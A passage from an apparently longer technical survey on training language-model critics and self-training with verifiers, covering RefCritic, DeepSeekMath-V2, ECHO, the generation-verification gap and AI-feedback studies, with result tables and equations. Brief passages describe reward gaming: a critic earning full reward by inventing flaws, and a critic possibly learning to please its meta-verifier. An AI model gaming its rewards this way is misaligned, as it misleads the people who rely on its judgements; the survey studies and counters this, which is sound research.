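where $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and $R_{\text{revision}}$ is the share of eight revisions that are right. The second term counts only if the first answer was wrong and the critic said so, which means that the critic can't profit from a wrong verdict. Training began with $\lambda=0$, because generating revisions is expensive, and then switched to $\lambda=1$. An ablation (a test that leaves out one part of a method) shows how much each reward contributed for Qwen2.5-14B.

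| Critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Imitation | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| Then the verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| Then more of the verdict reward | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| Or then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The full method raised Qwen's score on AIME 2025 by 6.8 points, and a version based on a stronger reasoning model gained 7.2, from 49.1% to 56.3%. Most of Qwen's gain came from training on verdicts, while rewarding revisions contributed only 1.6 points.

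This is surprising because imitation also improved verdicts, yet it failed. A likely explanation is that the critic had to learn to check solutions properly to earn the verdict reward on hard problems. During reinforcement, the Qwen critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500. It also became much better at finding the first wrong step in a solution, although the training data never marked wrong steps. It scored 68.0 on ProcessBench, a test of this skill, compared with 49.7 for the untrained model.

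Longer critiques also take more computation, and a critic that reasons for 3,500 tokens may be solving the problem itself. For the stronger reasoning model, a plain vote over eight answers reached 61.6% on AIME 2025, compared with 56.3% for one round of critique, though the vote probably used more computation. The gains in *RefCritic* are good evidence that better critiques lead to better revisions, but weaker evidence that critique is the best use of the tokens.

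### Training the diagnosis

A critic can earn a reward for correct verdicts even when its reasons are wrong. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* with mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key. Experts scored each proof as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The critic listed the proof's problems and predicted the experts' score. If the experts gave $s$ and the critic predicted $s'$, its reward was $1-|s'-s|$. A critic could therefore give a fatally flawed proof a 0, invent the flaw and still receive the full reward.

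To prevent this, Shao and colleagues used experts' grades of critiques to train a *meta-verifier*, a second model that checks whether the problems named in a critique exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that a critique with the right score but an invented flaw no longer earned a high reward. The average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also assigned these grades, so part of the rise may reflect the critic learning to write critiques that it grades highly, even if they are no more accurate.

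In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) tried a version of this with GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier and found little effect. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because their critic was far smaller, with 8 billion parameters, and they couldn't use the original meta-verifier.

Their own method needs no grader. It relies on the fact that a model can often find an error by comparing an answer with a correct solution, even if it can't find the error alone. Two copies of the same model act as teacher and student. The teacher sees the problem $x$, the answer $y$ and a reference solution $s$, while the student sees only $x$ and $y$. Training reduces the difference between the critiques they would write:

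$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\; D\big(V_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y)\;\|\;V^{*}(\cdot\mid x,y,s)\big),$$

where $V_\theta$ and $V^*$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible critique and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The student also earns a reward for correct verdicts. After training, it works without reference solutions.

The student practises on critiques it writes itself and learns from the teacher's probabilities how it should have continued at each point. Copying critiques written by the teacher brought no gain, perhaps because the student never learned to continue sensibly once its own critique had departed from the teacher's. Rewarding verdicts alone helped only slightly.

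Wu and Raghunathan tested the critic on problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time, with up to 20 rounds of revision. In mathematics, accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained critic and 27.4% with the trained one. In science, accuracy was 11.4% with the untrained critic and 42.4% with the trained one. On science questions that the model had never solved in its initial attempts, accuracy was 2.1% and 21.0%, respectively. A trained critic with half as many parameters did almost as well in mathematics, at 26.4%.

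Another experiment separated the diagnosis from the verdict by taking every critic's verdict from the answer key, so that only the accompanying text differed. Compared with a bare statement that the answer appeared to be wrong, the untrained critic's comments added 5.2 points on the mathematics problems, and the trained critic's comments added another 3.2. Training had therefore improved the diagnosis or repair suggestions, not only the decision about when to stop.

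The results still depended on the reviser. With equal computation, revision worked better than choosing among fresh answers for the original Qwen3-8B, but worse for a generator that had been trained at length only to produce good first attempts. Wu and Raghunathan attribute the worse result to the generator never having learned to use feedback, so they trained it further inside the loop.

| Reviser and critic | First answer | After 20 rounds | Gain |
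|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on first attempts | 23.7 | 30.4 | 6.7 |
| Trained in the loop with its own critiques | 29.8 | 39.4 | 9.6 |
| Trained in the loop with the trained critic | 31.2 | 43.3 | 12.1 |

Teaching the reviser to use feedback added 2.9 points to the gain from revision, and using the better critic added another 2.5. In this experiment, neither the critic nor the reviser clearly limited the gain more than the other.

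### When critics go stale

A critic trained on one model's mistakes may become less useful as that model improves. In an online shopping task, the model might at first fail to open product pages, but later open them and choose the right product in the wrong size. A critic that has learned to explain how to open pages would then be of little help, and researchers call such a critic *stale*.

Shao and colleagues dealt with this by retraining their critic on the improved generator's proofs. Expert scoring became slow as the errors grew subtler, so they automated it. The critic examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported problem. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score passed the check, the proof received that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.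 In the last two iterations, this process replaced human scoring entirely.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, instead trained the critic and the model it advises at the same time. In their method, ECHO, the model attempts a task and receives an official score. The critic sees the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques, and the model makes a new attempt with each. The model's reward depends on the new score $s_r$, and the critic's on the improvement over the old score $s_o$:

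$$R_{\text{critic}} = \ln\frac{1-s_o+0.1}{1-s_r+0.1}.$$

The logarithm gives more weight to improvements near a perfect score. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns the critic a reward of 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05. Without the logarithm, training would give the critic little reward for finding the small faults that remain in good attempts.

The researchers tested Qwen3-4B on online shopping (WebShop), simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and questions that require searching (DeepSearch). They compared ECHO with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a version that kept the critic frozen.

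| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Critic trained alongside | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

On ALFWorld and SciWorld, training with the frozen critic was worse than training with no critic. Li and colleagues suggest that the frozen critic gave irrelevant advice, which the model followed too closely. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staleness, because freezing the critic from the start also meant it got no training, so it may have been a poor critic throughout. A cleaner test would be to train a critic to advise an early version of the model, freeze it, and measure how its usefulness changes as the model keeps training.

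Two other observations support the idea of staleness more directly. Failures from early, middle and late training had different causes, although some causes persisted on ALFWorld and SciWorld. On WebShop, the frozen critic looked strong early but fell behind later.

Li and colleagues also checked whether ECHO's critiques helped more than retrying alone. At three phases of training, they let the model retry each task eight times with critiques and eight times without. The table shows the average change in score from the first attempt.

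| Task | Phase | Retry without critique | Retry with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Early | +0.81 | +6.54 |
| WebShop | Middle | +0.59 | +5.42 |
| WebShop | Late | +0.23 | +7.54 |
| SciWorld | Early | +0.32 | +2.82 |
| SciWorld | Middle | +0.43 | +3.65 |
| SciWorld | Late | +0.34 | +3.78 |

Plain retries achieved almost nothing in any phase of training, while critiques helped at least as much late in training as early on. The critiques also became more specific. On WebShop, the share that pointed to a precise error or decision rose from 13% to 42%, and the share that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%. The table shows that ECHO's critic stayed useful, but it has no figures for a frozen critic, so we can't tell how quickly one would have become less useful. ECHO's critic also had an advantage over a plain retry because it could see the official score and the scoring rules.

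### Where the critic's knowledge comes from

Nearly all of these critics learned from an outside source of truth. CTRL used program tests, *RefCritic* and *Critique-RL* used answer keys, and Wu and Raghunathan used reference solutions. *DeepSeekMath-V2* started from expert scores, and ECHO used the official scores of its simulated tasks. The experiments show that better critiques can raise the accuracy of an unchanged reviser, but not that a model can become a better critic by learning only from its own judgement. They also leave open how to train critics for essays or plans, which have no reliable answer key.

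To test their method on news summaries, Xi and colleagues replaced the answer key with a *reward model*, a model trained to score text. An untrained critic raised the average score by 0.25 points, and the trained critic raised it by 1.12. But the same reward model guided the training and scored the final summaries, so the higher scores may not reflect an improvement that readers would notice.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, provide a better test because people also compared the results. The tasks were conversation, summaries, question answering, mathematics and programming. For each critique, the reviser wrote five new answers, and a judge model compared each with the original. The critique's reward was the share of new answers that the judge preferred, with ties counting as half. For comparison, the researchers trained another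 critic on the judge's preferences between the critiques themselves.

People then compared revisions guided by the two critics, with 40 examples per task.

| Task | Preferred revisions from the critic trained on revisions | Preferred revisions from the critic trained on critiques | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 35.0% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Summaries | 30.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Question answering | 47.5% | 37.5% | 15.0% |
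| Mathematics | 57.5% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Programming | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |

Rewarding revisions had a clear advantage in mathematics and programming, where answers are easiest to check. With so few examples, the differences on the other three tasks could be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues found that people's preferences between critiques didn't always match their preferences between the resulting revisions. They compared their critic with three others, one of which was trained on preferences between critiques. People liked that one's critiques best of the three, but the revisions they led to were only about as good as those from the other two. Its analyses were thorough, but its suggestions were often vague. This is a reason to reward critiques for the revisions they lead to, even where those revisions are hard to judge. The judge didn't have to be stronger than the critic. Training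 worked about as well when the critic model itself compared the revisions as it did with most of the other judges, although GPT-4, rather than people, made that assessment.

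## Training a model on its own judgements

Developers can also train a model on its own judgements, without the tests, answer keys or expert scores that most trained critics learned from. The procedure repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. The same model judges the answers, for example by calling each one correct or incorrect.
3. Developers train the model to write answers like the ones it preferred.

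The new model then answers the questions again and judges its new answers. In the simplest versions, the judge gives only a verdict or a score, and the model doesn't revise its answers. No new facts enter the process, so the model can improve only if it recognises right answers better than it produces them.

A model can get much worse if it trains on its own outputs without filtering them first. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows this with a model that draws handwritten digits. Repeated training on its own unfiltered images badly degraded the digits, while filtering the images with a verifier kept them much clearer.

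### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* measures how much a model's judgement can improve its answers. Let $M$ be the model that writes the answers and $J(M)$ its average accuracy. A judge $V$ scores each answer $y$ to a question $x$, and a rule $w$ turns the score into a weight. Reweighting the answers gives a new distribution,

$$M_V(y\mid x)\;\propto\;M(y\mid x)\;w\big(V(x,y)\big),$$

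and the generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in accuracy:

$$\text{gap}(M,V)=J(M_V)-J(M).$$

In self-training, $M$ and $V$ are the same model. The simplest rule gives accepted answers a weight of 1 and rejected answers a weight of 0. The gap is then the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

In the paper's example, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes, so the right answer is $10. The model writes five answers and judges each one.

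| Answer | Right? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Yes | Correct |
| $10 | Yes | Correct |
| $6 | No | Incorrect |
| $10 | Yes | Incorrect |
| $8 | No | Correct |

Three of the five answers are right, or 60%. Of the three that the judge accepts, two are right, or 66.7%. The gap is therefore 6.7 points. The *relative gap* is this gap divided by the room for improvement, which is 40 points here, or 17%.

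The critic's error rates from the mathematical model show what determines the gap. If the judge rejects a share $d$ of wrong answers and a share $f$ of right ones, filtering changes the odds of a right answer to this question by a fixed factor:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1-f}{1-d}.$$

In the example, $d$ is one half and $f$ is one third, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 2. The gap is zero if the judge rejects right and wrong answers equally often, and negative if it rejects right ones more often.

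If $d$ and $f$ never changed and training reproduced the filtered answers exactly, each round would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 4/3, and accuracy on this question would approach 100%. So when accuracy levels off below that, either training has failed to reproduce the filtered answers or the judge no longer distinguishes the remaining right answers from the wrong ones.

### Which models and tasks have a gap

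To measure the gap, the researchers sampled 128 answers per question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, which have not yet had chat training. The smallest models solved some of the mathematics problems, but with nearly every judging method they had no positive gap on mathematics.

Among larger models, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining. This held when models reasoned before giving a score, but not for every way of judging. The absolute gap didn't show the same trend, partly because better models have less room to improve. Chat-tuned models, the kind most people use, didn't reliably show the trend in the relative gap.

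The researchers also let one model judge another's answers. The table shows the gap in percentage points for Qwen2 models on grade-school mathematics.

| Generator | 0.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 7B | 4.9 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Larger judges are better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the gap grows from left to right. It mostly shrinks from top to bottom, for two reasons. First, doubling the odds of a right answer raises accuracy from 50% to 67%, but from 90% only to 95%. Second, a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, cites a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. The first effect can shrink the gap but can't make it negative, so the small judge must have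 favoured wrong answers in the bottom row, where its gap is below zero.

On some tasks, filtering a model's answers by its own judgements barely changes accuracy. Qwen2 models answered between 7% and 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering changed their accuracy by less than one point. The researchers suggest that a model needs the same fact to check a trivia answer as to produce it.

In Sudoku, by contrast, checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in, yet only the largest models had a substantial gap on 4-by-4 puzzles. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17 points. Smaller models gained nothing, so a task can be easy to check in principle without a given model being able to check it. The researchers suggest this is because models see many examples of checked mathematics in pretraining but few of checked Sudoku, though they didn't test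 this.

### How repeated training uses up the gap

The researchers then trained Qwen1.5 models on their own accepted answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate across model sizes. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged answers without reasoning first, the gap was gone after one round.

Accuracy is a less reliable measure of this process than the gap. In the first round, two of the models gained more accuracy than their gaps allowed, because training also taught them to put answers in the required format.

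The answers also became less varied. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, so the model answered more questions correctly in one try but fewer in many tries. This is probably because the model rejects some correct answers that it rarely gives. The review of imperfect verifiers reports a similar weakness in the verifier mentioned above, which rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

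Suppose a judge filters a model's answers to three questions. On the first, the judge rejects every wrong answer. On the second, it accepts right and wrong answers equally often. On the third, it accepts right answers half as often as wrong ones. Assume again that training exactly reproduces the accepted answers.

| | First question | Second question | Third question | Average accuracy | Average pass@16 |
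|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 60% | 10% | 43% | 94% |
| After round 1 | 100% | 60% | 5% | 55% | 86% |
| After round 3 | 100% | 60% | 1% | 54% | 73% |

All of the improvement comes from the first question and ends after one round. Further training only makes the right answer to the third question rarer. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes this as a selection process that removes the errors the verifier can detect and keeps the ones it can't.

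*Mind the Gap* includes a good test of this explanation. When the researchers repeated the training with correct labels in place of the model's judgements, variety no longer fell. It fell again when they used a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. Training on filtered answers therefore doesn't have to reduce variety. In this experiment, the judge's mistakes caused the loss, and even a much larger judge made enough mistakes to cause it.

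### Equations for the slowdown

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes equations for the whole training curve. For each question, the model writes 16 answers and scores them. The method discards the low-scoring answers and trains the model on the remaining answer to which the model assigns the highest probability for its length.

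They measure ability by uncertainty, not accuracy. An answer's uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so lower is better. $U_s$ is the average uncertainty of a single answer (solving), and $U_v$ that of the answer picked from the 16 (judging). The difference between them drives improvement in both:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha E,\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta E,\qquad E\approx k\,(U_s-U_v)-b.$$

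Here $t$ is training time, $E$ is the driving force, and $\alpha$, $\beta$, $k$ and $b$ are constants. Solving improves faster than judging ($\alpha>\beta$), so the difference shrinks and progress slows. The solution is

$$U_s(t)\approx U_{s,\infty}+\frac{\alpha\,\delta}{\alpha-\beta}\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t},\qquad U_{s,\infty}=U_{s,0}-\frac{\alpha\,\delta}{\alpha-\beta},$$

where $\delta=U_{s,0}-U_{v,0}-b/k$ is the part of the initial difference that training can use up, and $U_{s,\infty}$ is the predicted limit.

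Suppose that uncertainty starts at 100 for solving and 60 for judging, that progress stops when the difference reaches 10, and that $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$. Then $\delta$ is 30, and uncertainty falls by 40 for solving, to a limit of 60, and by 10 for judging, to 50. If judging had started at 50 instead, the limit for solving would be about 47, so better initial judging makes the final model better at solving.

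The formula also implies, oddly, that a model that starts out worse at solving can end up better. If solving started at 120 and judging still started at 60, the limit would be 53. The equations are therefore safer to use as a description of one training run than as a way to compare models.

Over ten epochs (passes through the training data), the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in Phi-4-mini's uncertainty, and results were similar for the other small models. But many processes produce a curve that falls quickly and then flattens, and Sun and colleagues fitted the constants to the same ten epochs. Predicting the later epochs from the first few would be a harder test. The difference between solving and judging also shrank at a rate roughly linear in its size, which is somewhat more direct evidence.

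A bigger problem is that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee right answers. Accuracy usually rose as uncertainty fell, but when Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini trained on competition mathematics with true-or-false judgements, accuracy eventually fell while uncertainty kept falling, so the models were becoming surer of wrong answers. The method also favours probable answers when it picks from the 16, so $U_v$ would tend to be below $U_s$ even if the model's scores were worthless.

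### What a little outside data changes

Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. In their equations, outside data improves judging, and the final result depends on how much is added, not when. They tested this by adding the data in the first epoch, in the eighth, or evenly over all epochs. The table shows accuracy on the training problems.

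| | Phi-4-mini, MATH | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.3 | 36.0 | 73.4 | 63.1 |
| Own judgements only | 45.1 | 49.2 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Outside data in first epoch | 46.3 | 53.5 | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| Outside data spread evenly | 46.6 | 52.7 | 88.4 | 88.2 |
| Outside data in eighth epoch | 45.8 | 51.3 | 88.9 | 87.2 |

Outside data helped on MATH, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 60%, well above both self-trained models. It helped little or not at all on GSM8K, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 91% and the self-trained models scored almost as high. Sun and colleagues conclude that it hardly matters when the outside data is added. This holds for three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, but Llama gained 4.3 points on MATH when the data was added early and only 2.1 when it was added late.

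### When a poor judge makes the model worse

Developers often use a larger model as the judge and keep it unchanged during training. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) tested how accurate such a judge has to be. The model in training, which had 2 billion parameters and could read both images and text, wrote four answers to each question. A judge with 3 to 8 billion parameters then scored them. If the scores of the best and worst answers were far enough apart, those two answers went into a *replay buffer*, a store of examples that training draws from repeatedly. Training then made the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the lower-scoring one.

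The table shows the judges' accuracy and the change in the trained model's accuracy, in percentage points. MMMU contains university-level questions and MathVista contains mathematics problems, both with images. The model started at 17.9% on MMMU and 46.5% on MathVista.

| Judge | Accuracy on MMMU | Effect on MMMU | Accuracy on MathVista | Effect on MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.3% | −10.9 | 55.5% | +5.5 |
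| Qwen3-VL-4B | 19.2% | −7.9 | 65.5% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.7% | −5.9 | 35.0% | +7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.0% | −3.4 | 66.0% | +8.6 |

Every judge with an accuracy of 23% or less made the model worse, and every judge with 35% or more made it better. Developers usually watch the training loss, but it fell throughout the MMMU runs, even when the model got worse. Three of the judges also lowered a second model's MMMU score by 4 to 7 points.

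The harmful and helpful cases come from different tasks, so these results don't establish a general threshold between 23% and 35%. Lin suggests requiring the judge to be at least as accurate as the untrained model. That rule would have allowed the two most harmful judges on MMMU, at 23.3% and 19.2%, and excluded the 7-billion-parameter judge that helped on MathVista.

On MMMU, the more accurate judges did more harm. Lin's explanation is that a nearly random judge makes errors that cancel out, while a confident but wrong judge pushes the model consistently in one direction. The buffer makes this worse because it admits only pairs with a large difference in score, the ones the judge is surest about. Lin proves that such a buffer makes training less noisy when these pairs point in the right direction on average. The proof doesn't cover the harmful case, and Lin checked it only in simulation.

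The accuracy figures also make this explanation hard to assess. Lin counts how often a judge's yes-or-no verdict matches the official scoring, so a random judge should be right about half the time, not 8%. Perhaps the weakest judges did less harm because they often failed to give usable scores and so produced fewer training pairs. Most results come from only two runs, and the second model didn't show the same clear order.

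Still, other research supports the view that the kind of error matters. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to exploit lead to plateaus or collapse. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) compared different filters for self-training on code while keeping the training method fixed. It attributes the differences in results to *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a code verifier that accepted most of the right programs but still gave poor training rewards. It had lower precision than a larger verifier, but each was tested in only one training run, so the comparison doesn't show that low precision was the cause.

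Above the harmful range, a more accurate judge added little benefit. On MathVista, raising the judge's accuracy from 55.5% to about 66% increased the gain by three to four points, but a judge with 35% accuracy produced a larger gain than the one with 55.5%. Each additional round also helped less than the one before. In two three-round runs with the largest judge, average accuracy was 51.5% after the first round, 56.0% after the second and 58.0% after the third.

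### How far self-training falls short of correct labels

The most direct way to measure what a model loses by judging itself is to repeat the training with correct labels. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) does this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model has to work out who is who, and puzzles with more people are harder.

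Gemma 3 4B judged each of its answers several times and was trained only on those with a clear enough majority of verdicts. Repetition matters because a single judgement can be incoherent. In one of Wu and Raghunathan's examples, an untrained judge labelled an answer about packing squares incorrect and then gave reasons why the answer was right.

| Training | Own judgements | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
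| None | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Puzzles with 2–3 people | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Puzzles with 2–5 people, mixed | 41.1 | 48.8 |
| Puzzles with 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

Qi and colleagues report a shortfall of about 8 to 13 points, but they measure every method against the best result with correct labels. The shortfall is 6 to 9 points in the table's like-for-like comparisons.

Their most informative experiment repeated self-training on the easiest puzzles. Accuracy rose to 40.7% after one round, 43.3% after two and 44.1% after three. When they used correct labels for the third round instead, it reached 52.6%. Those labels only marked which of the model's own answers were right, so the model was still producing right answers it could have learned from. It had stopped improving mainly because it couldn't identify them.

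Judging isn't the only limit, however. On puzzles with six to eight people, the model reached at most about 30% even with correct labels.

The shortfall nearly disappeared when a larger model, Gemma 3 12B, criticised and revised its answers. Each training pair consisted of an answer the model judged wrong and a revision it judged right. The model reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% after training with correct labels. But the run with correct labels didn't include revision, and might have scored higher with it. The 1-billion-parameter model gained nothing from revision, partly because it often changed right answers to wrong ones.

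Self-training also helped much less on ordinary mathematics. After training on 20,000 problems, many without checkable answers, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 and nothing on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't reliably recognise plausible but flawed solutions, though the test problems also differed from the training problems.

### Three explanations for the plateau

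The first explanation, *exhausted judgement*, is that the model has removed the errors it can recognise. This fits the shrinking gap in *Mind the Gap* and the large gain that Qi and colleagues got from a single round with correct labels.

A second explanation is *lost variety*. If the model almost never produces right answers to some questions any more, even a perfect judge has few to select. In the three-question example, eight new answers to the third question would include at least one right answer 57% of the time before training, but about 10% of the time after three rounds. *Progress or Regress?* found that self-improvement could raise benchmark scores while making answers less varied and worsening performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

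However, the loss of variety isn't always large enough to explain a plateau. Sun and colleagues saw only a slight fall in pass@k for large $k$, and Qi and colleagues found pass@32 largely unchanged. Where variety does fall, the experiment with correct labels suggests that bad judgement is the underlying cause.

According to the third explanation, *sharpening*, self-training makes a model give its preferred answers more consistently but doesn't teach it to solve new problems. Progress stops when there is little inconsistency left to remove. Qi and colleagues favour this account because accuracy on a single try rose while pass@32 hardly changed. The equations of Sun and colleagues also fit it well, since they track the model's growing certainty.

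Sharpening and exhausted judgement are compatible explanations. Sharpening makes the model more consistent, and the quality of its judgement helps determine whether it becomes more consistent in right answers or wrong ones. In the puzzle experiment, sharpening alone can't explain why progress stopped, because the model improved by another 9 points once it had correct labels.

Gains can shrink even when judgement is perfect. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) studied self-training on problems with a freely available verifier. In the second round, pass@8 rose by 2.8 points on hard problems, with gains in all four runs. On easy problems, where the model was already close to the maximum, the average gain of 1.9 points was indistinguishable from zero.

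A plateau may also come from the method of judging, not from the limit of what the model can recognise. *Mind the Gap* found that a model's verdicts on the same answers often differed between methods. Keeping only the answers that passed several methods usually widened the gap in quality between the kept answers and the model's answers overall. The paper didn't test whether switching methods would restart stalled training.

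## Training a model on another model's feedback

A model that trains on its own judgements usually stops improving once it has removed the errors it can recognise. Another model may recognise different errors, so its feedback could take the *student*, the model in training, further. The feedback could also hold the student back, if the student only learns to be as good as its critic. Much depends on what the other model supplies:

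- Answers to copy. The student learns to write what the other model would have written, mistakes included.
- Preferences. The critic picks the better of two answers, and training makes that answer more likely.
- Written critiques. The student revises its answers using the critic's comments and learns from the result.

Copying another model's answers ties the student most closely to that model's level. A student trained on preferences or critiques still writes its own answers, so it can in principle surpass the critic. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) orders such methods by how much of the critic's judgement they keep, from the full text of a critique down to a single score.

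### Copying a stronger model or learning its preferences

In 2023 and early 2024, developers often trained open chat models in two stages. The model first imitated answers from a *teacher* model and then learned from a critic's preferences. The second stage often brought large gains. But the teacher was commonly GPT-3.5 and the critic GPT-4, so the second stage also introduced a stronger model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested whether the preferences deserved the credit. They trained Llama, Mistral and other base models on the same instructions in three ways:

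1. Imitate GPT-3.5's answers to all the instructions.
2. Imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of them, then learn GPT-4's preferences on the rest.
3. Imitate GPT-4's answers to all of them.

GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 other instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. The second method could raise a model's win rate by more than ten points over the first, but the third did at least as well as the second for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers that the model imitated and judged the pairs, the preference stage added little or nothing. Most of the apparent gain from preferences came from using a critic stronger than the teacher.

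The test favoured training on preferences, because GPT-4 judged the final answers with the same prompt it had used as critic. It may also have favoured training by imitation, if GPT-4 rates answers in its own style more highly.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that preference training is limited by the answers the student already produces. If the student gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_s(y)$ and the critic's reward for it is $r(y)$, the ideal result of training is

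$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_s(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means harder training. Suppose that 70% of a student's answers are poor (reward 0), 29.9% are fair (0.5) and 0.1% are excellent (1). With $\beta=0.1$, training raises the share of excellent answers to 33%. But if only one answer in 100,000 is excellent at the start, the share after training is 0.5%, even though the critic never makes a mistake. Imitation doesn't have this limit, because a teacher can supply answers that the student would almost never have tried.

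In one of their results, the base model's ability to learn from preferences seems to have mattered more than the quality of the sampled answers. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when the preference pairs included its own answers, and 68.5% when they included answers from the much weaker Llama 7B. Llama reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. If the quality of the sampled answers were the main limit, Mistral should have lost more than 2.6 points when trained with Llama's answers.

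Other studies show that preferences can help without a stronger critic. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which AI feedback worked even though the critic and the student started from the same model. According to *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), a student trained on feedback from a critic its own size beat a model trained only by imitation. This doesn't contradict Sharma and colleagues, because the imitation-trained model might have done better if it had imitated a stronger model's answers.

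*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that preference training can improve a model beyond the quality of its supervision, even when the preferred answers are weak. A preference for a weak answer over an even weaker one still shows which direction is better, whereas a strong student that copied the weak answers would probably get worse. The critic's accuracy also matters. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) used a better method to train the reward model, which made its scores more accurate, and the students trained on those scores also did better.

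### Collecting right answers with a critic's help

Preference training can't reinforce a right answer that the student never gives. A written critique may help, because the student might find the right answer after reading it. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, built a training method on this idea.

The student model, Llama3-8B, answered each mathematics problem several times, and the researchers checked its answers against an answer key. They added the right answers to a training set. A critic model commented on the wrong ones, the student revised them, and the researchers added the correct revisions to the set. They then trained the original model on this set and ran the cycle three times. The critic was the same size as the student and was trained on critiques written by GPT-4o.

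When the same cycle ran without critiques, the training set filled up with solutions to easy problems, and accuracy soon levelled off or fell. The table shows accuracy after each kind of training, with and without the critic's help at test time.

| Training | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, with critic | MATH, alone | MATH, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 54.8 | 63.3 | 17.2 | 24.3 |
| Own right answers | 64.6 | 70.2 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
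| Own right answers and right revisions | 75.5 | 75.8 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

Training with critiques added about 11 points over training without them, partly because hard problems got more attempts. Without those extra attempts, the student still reached 70.1% on GSM8K and 27.9% on MATH, well above training without critiques.

After training with critiques, the student gained almost nothing from the critic at test time. Xi and colleagues take this as a sign that the student had absorbed what the critic could teach. It hadn't absorbed everything, since the critic still improved a vote over five answers by 2.7 and 1.7 points, but the result suggests that the critic was starting to limit how much the student could improve. A better critic could probably have taken the student further, because GPT-4o's critiques raised even the model trained only by imitation to 79.5% on GSM8K and 40.0% on MATH.

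### Adding critiques to reinforcement learning

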